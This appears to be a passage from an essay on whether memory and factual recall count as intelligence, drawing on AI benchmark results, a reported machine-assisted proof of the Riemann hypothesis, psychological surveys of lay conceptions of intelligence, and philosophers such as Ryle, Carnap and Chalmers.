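Reasoning helps much less with questions about obscure facts. OpenAI's SimpleQA test, published in 2024, has 4,326 short questions, each with a single correct answer. OpenAI kept only questions that one of its models had got wrong at least once, so scores are lower than they would be for everyday facts. GPT-4o answered 38% correctly without tools. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, scored only slightly higher, at 43%. GPT-4.5, a much larger model from early 2025, scored about 63%, which is consistent with larger models storing more facts.

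Searching made a bigger difference. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o that could search the web scored 90%. It had access to a very large store of facts, but it probably hadn't memorised many more of them.

Whether this is the model's own recall depends on what counts as part of the agent. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers discuss the case of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the address in the notebook is one of Otto's beliefs, because he always carries the notebook, consults it easily and trusts it. They also suggest it may matter that he once accepted the information himself.

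By these standards, there is a good case for counting the notes Astra wrote during a game as part of its memory, at least until the game ends. The case is weaker for a web page it finds, because someone else wrote the page and Astra has to decide whether to trust it. Finding the page also takes some ability, since Astra must choose search terms and notice when a page answers a slightly different question.

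On the performance view, the model with a search engine is a more successful agent than the model without one. Anyone making the comparison has to specify which of the two they mean, though, because a model that scores 90% with search may drop to 38% when the connection fails. *A Definition of AGI*, by contrast, doesn't let search make up for poor memory. An employer might reasonably care about a pharmacist's scores both with and without a database, since the database will usually, but not always, be available.

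### A proof that nobody had written

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence against the idea that language models only recall. Some recent results fall between recall and discovery. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude rewrote a known proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This took 11 days and produced proofs of 30,300 smaller theorems. Mathematicians had already found the main argument, but they leave out many steps that a computer needs, so Claude had to supply them.

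In August 2026, Claude tried and failed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a particular function equals zero, which has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic reported that Claude had nonetheless drawn on decades of earlier research to raise the share of the function's zeros known to fit the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved.

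Three months later, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Claude can't have recalled the proof, because nobody had found one and so no training text contained one. It certainly recalled many definitions, theorems and methods, as any mathematician would. Combining stored pieces in a new way and getting a correct result is generalisation. Someone could object that this is only recombination, but by that standard few human proofs would count as generalisation either.

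Claude must have had some way of choosing promising steps, because trying steps at random until the computer accepted them would be very unlikely to produce a proof. If each line offered only two choices, a 100-line proof would have about 10^30 possible versions. Claude's way of choosing may have come from patterns in earlier proofs. Judging its intelligence by efficiency would also require knowing how many attempts it made and how much computation they took.

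Alpöge deserves some of the credit, because he guided the approach until, in words quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But his credit differs from that due to the people who wrote Block's table, who had thought of every reply in advance. Alpöge couldn't have stored the proof in Claude, because he didn't have it.

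On the novelty view, the proof is strong evidence of intelligence, since both the goal and the answer were new. It also satisfies the performance view, though even a famous theorem is only a small part of a wide range of environments. On the mechanism view, the proof rules out simple lookup but doesn't show which process produced it. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's organisers connect the proof with success in the games, because both draw on setting goals, planning, exploration and memory.

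## Ordinary usage, and whether a definition may depart from it

Block's argument depends on people refusing to call his machine intelligent once they know how it works. Chen objects to Chollet's definition because nobody normally says that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Both appeal to ordinary usage, so their arguments work only if people do use the word as Block and Chen suppose, and only if a definition has to follow that usage.

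### What Americans mean by "intelligent"

In 1981, Sternberg and three colleagues published the best-known study of how people use the word "intelligence". *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980), a technical report, had already described the study's three experiments. In the first, people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains listed behaviours typical of intelligence, academic intelligence, everyday intelligence or unintelligence. Experts and members of the public then rated these behaviours. In the last experiment, members of the public read descriptions of fictitious people and judged how intelligent they were.

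In *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, Sternberg (1985) summarises the three groups that the public's ratings formed. Practical problem-solving included reasoning logically and seeing all aspects of a problem. Verbal ability included speaking clearly and conversing well, and social competence included admitting mistakes and taking an interest in the world. The experts' ratings formed similar groups.

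None of these groups is mainly about memory or knowing facts. However, Coane, Cipollini and colleagues (2023) point out in *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory* that the public's verbal group included being knowledgeable about a particular field. The experts' groups included having a good vocabulary and applying knowledge to problems, but stored information did not clearly fit into any of them.

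Sternberg concluded that people judge others' intelligence by how closely they resemble their idea of an ideally intelligent person. If so, a feature can count towards intelligence without being necessary or sufficient for it. Flying, for example, makes an animal more like a typical bird, although penguins can't fly and bats can. Similarly, someone who knows many facts resembles the ideal in one respect. A one-sentence definition is unlikely to match such a concept in every case.

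Coane and colleagues asked about knowledge and memory more directly. In 2020 they had 402 Americans aged 18 to 32 write down what "being intelligent", "knowing" and "remembering" meant to them. When defining "being intelligent", 49% mentioned knowledge, the most common theme, and only 1% mentioned memory. When defining "knowing", only 1% mentioned intelligence. So they seem to expect an intelligent person to know things, but don't seem to think that knowing something takes intelligence. Coane and colleagues call this idea of intelligence "Knowledge Plus", meaning that an intelligent person has knowledge and uses it to solve problems and learn more.

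The method may have exaggerated the importance of knowledge. The three questions came in random order, so many people had just written about knowing when they got to intelligence. But just as many had written about remembering, and hardly any of them mentioned memory in their answers about intelligence. People may also mention knowledge without requiring it, just as someone who defines summer may mention sunshine and still accept that a wet July is summer.

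### How people react to a hard quiz

*The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings* (Coane, Cipollini and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that the same people then took part in. They rated how far a general-knowledge test reflects someone's intelligence, giving an average of about 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. About a third of them then took a quiz of 15 questions so obscure that almost nobody can answer them unaided. With four answers to choose from, they got 25% right, the same as if they had guessed.

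Afterwards they rated their intelligence about a third of a point lower, and their ratings of their knowledge fell more than twice as far. People who had taken an easy quiz or done an unrelated task didn't change their ratings of their intelligence. So people who considered recalling facts only a moderate guide to intelligence still took their own failure to recall some as a sign that they were less intelligent.

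In the first round of the experiment, Coane and colleagues falsely told the quiz-takers that half the population knew the answers. Those who took the hard quiz also lowered their estimate of how well such quizzes reflect intelligence, perhaps to protect their opinion of themselves. Without the false information, this estimate hardly changed. So what people say about the connection between knowledge and intelligence can depend on how well they have just done on a quiz.

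People also treat others' recall as a sign of intelligence. Noba gives the example of the American national spelling bee, where children as young as eight spell words like "cymotrichous" and most viewers think of them as smart. The same chapter says that intelligence must be more than knowing and remembering facts. Neither dogs nor snakes know many facts, but the chapter points out that a dog that can learn tricks seems smarter than a snake that can't.

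Ordinary usage supports the novelty view less than one might expect. In a 1985 study, Sternberg asked professors of art, business, philosophy and physics, and members of the public, to rate how typical various behaviours were of an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person. Every group except the philosophers saw intelligence and wisdom as more alike than either was to creativity. This gives the novelty view little help, since wisdom suggests experience and creativity suggests doing something new. But coping with something new, such as a strange town, isn't the same as being creative, so the study is only weak evidence about whether people connect intelligence with new problems.

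### Memory for facts in other cultures

How important people consider memory to be for intelligence varies from place to place. In 1982 the psychologist M. J. Chen (not the Chen who criticises Chollet) and two colleagues found that Chinese students considered memory for facts important for intelligence, while Australian students thought it mattered very little. But in a 1988 study in Hong Kong, graduates of both Chinese-language and English-language schools rated memory less important than reasoning, social skills or numerical skill.

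*On Human Intelligence* reports another mixed result. A 1994 study by Chen found three factors in Chinese ideas of intelligence: verbal reasoning, non-verbal reasoning and rote memory. A 1997 study in Taiwan by Yang and Sternberg found five factors, including a general cognitive one and understanding other people, but none for memory. The results may differ because of who was asked, the methods used or when the studies took place. A separate memory factor shows only that people rated the memory items similarly, and they could have rated them all low.

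An older Chinese tradition gives more weight to how people acquire knowledge. According to *Human Abilities*, the Confucian view is that an intelligent person works hard at learning, enjoys it and continues throughout life. Someone who held this view might credit a quiz champion for years of study, whether or not the facts were useful.

The clearest case of knowledge counting as intelligence in *Street Smarts* (Curry, 2021) comes from Kenya. The Luo people have four words for different kinds of intelligence, one of which refers to intelligence based on knowledge. In the village of Usenge, where more than 95% of children have parasitic illnesses, Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko tested how well children knew and could use herbal remedies. Scores on this test did not correlate with scores on a test of abstract reasoning. Children who knew more about the remedies tended to do worse on a vocabulary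 test in English, the language of their school.

Many families in Usenge didn't particularly value formal schooling, and some people refused to take bookish children as apprentices. Remembering which plant treats which illness is part of being clever there, but remembering English words, which is also recall, may suggest that a child has the wrong priorities. So whether recall makes someone seem intelligent depends partly on whether the people judging them think the facts are worth knowing.

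### Ryle on being clever and knowing truths

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), argued that stupidity and ignorance are different. A well-informed person can be silly, and someone who is good at spotting a bad argument may be hopeless at remembering facts. When we call someone shrewd or silly, we are saying that they can or can't do certain kinds of things, not that they know or don't know some particular truth.

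Ryle adds that even when we judge someone's intellect, we care less about the "stocks of truths" they have retained than about whether they can find out truths for themselves and use them. When we complain that someone doesn't know a fact, we often do so because we think only a stupid person could have failed to learn it. This could explain why people who took the hard quiz lowered their opinion of their own intelligence. They may have thought a clever person would have picked up the answers somewhere.

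So far Ryle's account is close to a goal-directed definition, since both are about what someone can do. But he doesn't think success is enough. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal does its tricks perfectly, yet we don't call them intelligent. He writes, "To be intelligent is not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them." An intelligent performer notices and corrects mistakes, builds on successes and learns from other people's examples.

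A chess endgame tablebase plays perfectly, but it does none of these things, so Ryle would presumably have classed it with the clock. Block's machine is harder to exclude on these grounds. If the judge pointed out a mistake, it would apologise and correct itself, using a reply its programmers had stored.

Ryle also argues that intelligence can't consist only of recall. Suppose that acting intelligently always meant first bringing the right principle to mind. A hero who sees a man drowning has thousands of principles in memory. To think of the relevant one, the hero would need a principle about which principles to recall, then another to select that one, and so on forever. At some point people must be able to pick out what is relevant without first recalling a principle. They also have to apply it properly, since a soldier doesn't become a shrewd general just by agreeing with everything in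 Clausewitz's book on strategy.

The argument shows that an intelligent person needs at least one ability besides recall, but not that this ability has to be impressive. A few lines of code can find the right database entry when the question matches it exactly. Finding what is relevant is difficult only when the match is poor, as with the pharmacist's badly written prescriptions.

### Where usage and goal-directed definitions differ

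Goal-directed definitions often agree with ordinary usage. Curry reports that people across cultures use intelligence to predict and explain earned success, which excludes success from winning the lottery. On Curry's account, calling someone smart means that they are better than most people at solving intellectual problems that the speaker thinks are worth solving. Someone who holds the performance view could accept most of this.

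English speakers can say "She knows a great deal but isn't very intelligent" without contradicting themselves. On the performance view, this could be true only if her knowledge didn't help her achieve much across the range of situations that count. Most people who say it probably mean that she isn't good at working things out, and aren't making any claim about how much her knowledge helps her achieve.

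Ordinary speakers also seem to treat knowledge mainly as evidence of intelligence, whereas goal-directed definitions count what the knowledge helps a person achieve. Suppose a boy answers every question about the planets correctly, and his aunt thinks he is very bright. She then learns that he memorised the answers from a sheet that morning. She will probably become less sure that he is bright, although he knows as much about the planets as before and could still win the class quiz. Under a goal-directed definition, her discovery matters only if it changes how well she expects him to do elsewhere.

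Perhaps that is why she changes her mind. A child who learned the facts over several years from books and conversations probably understands and remembers other things too. So in people, the usual way of judging intelligence will mostly agree with a definition based on success, because wide knowledge usually comes with other abilities.

Curry also says that people who call someone smart aren't speculating about the mechanisms in that person's head. This seems to conflict with Block's view that the ordinary concept of intelligence depends on how someone arrives at an answer. But both could be right about most conversations. People normally assume that others think roughly as they do, so they consider the process only when they learn about something odd, such as Jones copying one grandmaster's moves against another.

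The questions in all these studies were about people, and usage may differ for machines. Millions of people call their phones and doorbells "smart", but few would say that a doorbell is intelligent. People also seem less willing to treat success as evidence of intelligence in machines, as the "AI effect" shows.

### Carnap's tests for a new concept

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar problem in 1950, when he wanted an exact definition of "probability". He used the word "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that scientists can use. Carnap thought that a replacement could be more or less satisfactory but not strictly right or wrong, because the everyday concept isn't clear enough to check it against. Chen uses the four tests Carnap proposed for judging how satisfactory a replacement is.

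The new concept has to be similar enough to the old one that people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one. Carnap didn't demand a perfect match, though, and wrote that "considerable differences are permitted". Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres. This definition is very exact, but it fails the test because it has nothing to do with what people mean by intelligence.

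Exactness requires clear rules for using the concept, so that scientists can connect it with other concepts. Chen criticises the Cambridge Dictionary for defining intelligence partly as the ability to "understand and learn well", since "understand" is about as vague as "intelligence". A fruitful concept is useful for stating many general laws. Simplicity comes last, because Carnap wanted a concept to be only as simple as the other three tests allow.

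Carnap's example of a successful replacement is "fish". People once used the word for roughly anything that lived in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists found a concept that excluded mammals more useful, because they could make many more generalizations about the remaining animals. The new concept still covered most of what people had called fish.

Someone could defend leaving recall out of intelligence in the same way, if scientists could state more laws about reasoning alone than about reasoning and knowledge together. The evidence is mixed. Reasoning and knowledge change differently with age, and brain damage can impair one much more than the other, so separate concepts for them are useful. But people who do well on tests of one usually do well on tests of the other, and psychologists need a concept that covers both to study this pattern.

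Carnap thought that people who argued about probability were often talking about two different things: how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and how often something happens in the long run. He gave them separate names and denied that any broader concept could cover both. Cattell similarly divided intelligence into fluid and crystallised, but he considered both to be intelligence. If "intelligence" is like "probability", some people who disagree about the quiz champion may just have different concepts in mind.

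Chen applies the four tests to six kinds of definition and prefers one based on prediction, which he extends to include benefiting from the predictions. Recall does well by this standard while things stay the same. For example, someone who has memorised a railway timetable can predict when trains are due until the times change.

Carnap's requirement that a new concept fit most of the old cases favours goal-directed definitions, since people have mostly used "intelligent" to compare one person with another. In those comparisons, success, knowledge and reasoning tend to go together, and a machine like Block's never comes up. But more than a billion people now use AI systems that can know far more than any human without having the other abilities that usually accompany such knowledge. A definition that matched ordinary usage in 1950 may therefore depart from it much more often today.

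Usage can also change to fit the cases. Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Someone who proposes a definition now can't be sure which usage it will have to fit in twenty years.

### Three reasons for departing from usage

Legg and Hutter stay close to usage by starting from definitions that experts had given. Using experts rather than the public probably makes little difference, since Sternberg found that the two groups had similar ideas of intelligence. But Legg and Hutter kept only what they thought the definitions had in common. Some experts mentioned memory or knowledge and others mentioned reasoning, so none of these appears in the final definition. The definition therefore applies to a machine that succeeds by lookup alone, though most of the experts had presumably never considered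 such a machine and might have objected to calling it intelligent.

By Carnap's other tests, universal intelligence is far more exact than any dictionary definition, although it leaves the choice of programming language open. However, it is hard to use in laws that researchers could check, because nobody can compute it.

Yudkowsky is less concerned with what most people mean by "intelligence". He proposes "efficient cross-domain optimization" as the meaning that "the wise should attach to the word", because the power to steer the future largely determines who wins when agents compete. A tiger can easily kill someone trapped in a pit with it, but it can't cope with an armoured tank or poisoned meat, because these are outside the situations it evolved to handle. A word for the ability to deal with such unfamiliar threats would be useful.

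This is a good reason for having the concept, but not for excluding recall from it. A general who has memorised the maps is harder to beat than an equally clever one who hasn't. Yudkowsky also relies on usage himself. He once asked a critic to imagine a program that rewrote itself, invented its own technology and flew off to Alpha Centauri, and expected the critic to find it absurd to deny that the program was intelligent.

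Chollet defends his definition as useful for research, because developers can raise a system's skill without making it any better at learning. In Carnap's terms, he accepts less similarity to ordinary usage in return for more fruitfulness. The ARC puzzles are some evidence that this was worthwhile, since for several years they revealed a weakness in language models that many exams had not.

However, Chollet could have done the same research without redefining "intelligence". His measure already has another name, skill-acquisition efficiency, and if he had used only that name, nobody would have had to conclude that a knowledgeable adult is less intelligent than a quick-learning child. He may have had a good reason to use the better-known word, since researchers who want to build artificial intelligence will work towards whatever they think intelligence is. But wanting to influence researchers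 doesn't show that other people use the word wrongly.

### Six cases

The table compares four of the main views with ordinary usage. The last column is partly a guess, because the surveys didn't ask about most of these cases.

| Case | Performance view | Efficiency view | Novelty view | Component view | Ordinary usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Almost none by itself | None by itself | None | Stored knowledge, but no ability to use it | Not intelligent |
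| Quiz champion | High in quizzes, and elsewhere if the facts help | High if only the time to answer counts | None for remembered answers | High for knowledge and retrieval | Knowledgeable, and probably clever |
| Endgame tablebase | Very low, because it covers so few situations | High for speed, low for storage | None | High for one tiny area of knowledge | Probably not intelligent |
| Block's machine | As high as a person's in conversation | Almost none | None | High for whatever a conversation can test | Intelligent, until people learn how it works |
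| Amnesic reasoner | Lower than before the amnesia | Good on short tasks, poor on repeated ones | High for solving new problems, low for learning | High for reasoning, very low for storing memories | Intelligent, with a bad memory |
| Quick-learning child | Low at first, but rising | Depends on whether lessons count | High for learning, lower for solving adult problems | High for learning, low for knowledge | Bright |

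No view matches ordinary usage throughout. The component view comes close for the three people, because it allows for someone being strong in one way and weak in another. But under that view, Block's machine scores high on nearly everything a conversation can test. The novelty view matches usage better for the machines but worse for the champion, whom most people would give at least some credit.

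People may treat knowledge as evidence of intelligence. A person who knows a lot probably learns well, but a machine may know a lot only because somebody put the information there. So people may give a person more credit than a machine for the same answer without meaning different things by "intelligent".

People with amnesia who can still reason are the clearest case in which the ordinary use of "intelligent" differs from success at achieving goals. The amnesic patient H.M. could no longer achieve many ordinary goals, but most people who met him would probably have said that he had lost his memory, not that he had become less intelligent.

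### Banning the word

Some disagreements about these cases may be only about words. In a famous example from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. The argument ends once they distinguish two meanings of "going round". The man goes round the squirrel if that means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side and then behind it.

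The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), turns this into a general method. The two sides stop using the disputed word and check whether they still disagree about anything that was part of the original argument. If they do, the dispute wasn't only about the word; if they don't, it probably was. The essay *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* takes its name from a party game in which players have to describe a word without saying it.

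Legg and Hutter's disagreement with Muehlhauser about resources seems to disappear under this method. Both sides would agree that the clever rat, with its smaller brain, solves the same problems as the human, and both think efficient machines are worth building. They disagree only about whether to call the rat more intelligent. Similarly, nobody in the debate about children and adults denies that a child may learn a new accent faster or that an adult copes better after missing the last train.

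Other disagreements remain even when they are stated without the word "intelligence". In 2024 Chollet and other researchers disagreed about whether language models could do more than memorise and interpolate, which can be put as whether the models can solve problems very different from anything in their training. The answer makes a practical difference to anyone who uses one. The results on ARC-AGI-3 and the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude are evidence that some models can now solve such problems.

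Whether knowledge is part of intelligence or only a sign of it is partly a question about words. If everyone agreed about what knowledge does, it would hardly matter whether they called it part of intelligence. But they may not agree. One person might expect a year of learning history and science to make a pupil better at solving unfamiliar problems, while another expects it only to improve quiz scores. A school could test who is right without defining intelligence.

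Block's machine is the hardest case. Everyone agrees that it gives sensible replies, looks them up and has nothing to say after an hour. If those were the only facts at issue, the remaining dispute would be about words. But Block also says that the machine has no thought or reason, and McDermott isn't willing to rule out that it does. They could ban the word "thought", and then "reason", but they might eventually run out of other words for what they disagree about. Chalmers allows that some concepts may be so basic that nobody can express them in other terms, in which case a real disagreement can remain even if banning words doesn't reveal it. It isn't clear whether thought is one of these concepts. Legg and Hutter can avoid the question, since they care only about how well the machine does.

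Some of the remaining disagreements are about values. In one of Curry's examples, an American teacher considers a child from Usenge unintelligent, while the child's uncle considers her intelligent. Curry says that neither is wrong, because they judge her by different standards. If they stopped using the word "intelligent", they could agree that she knows dozens of remedies and very little English. They would still disagree about whether remedies or English is more worth learning, and so about whether she should stay in school.
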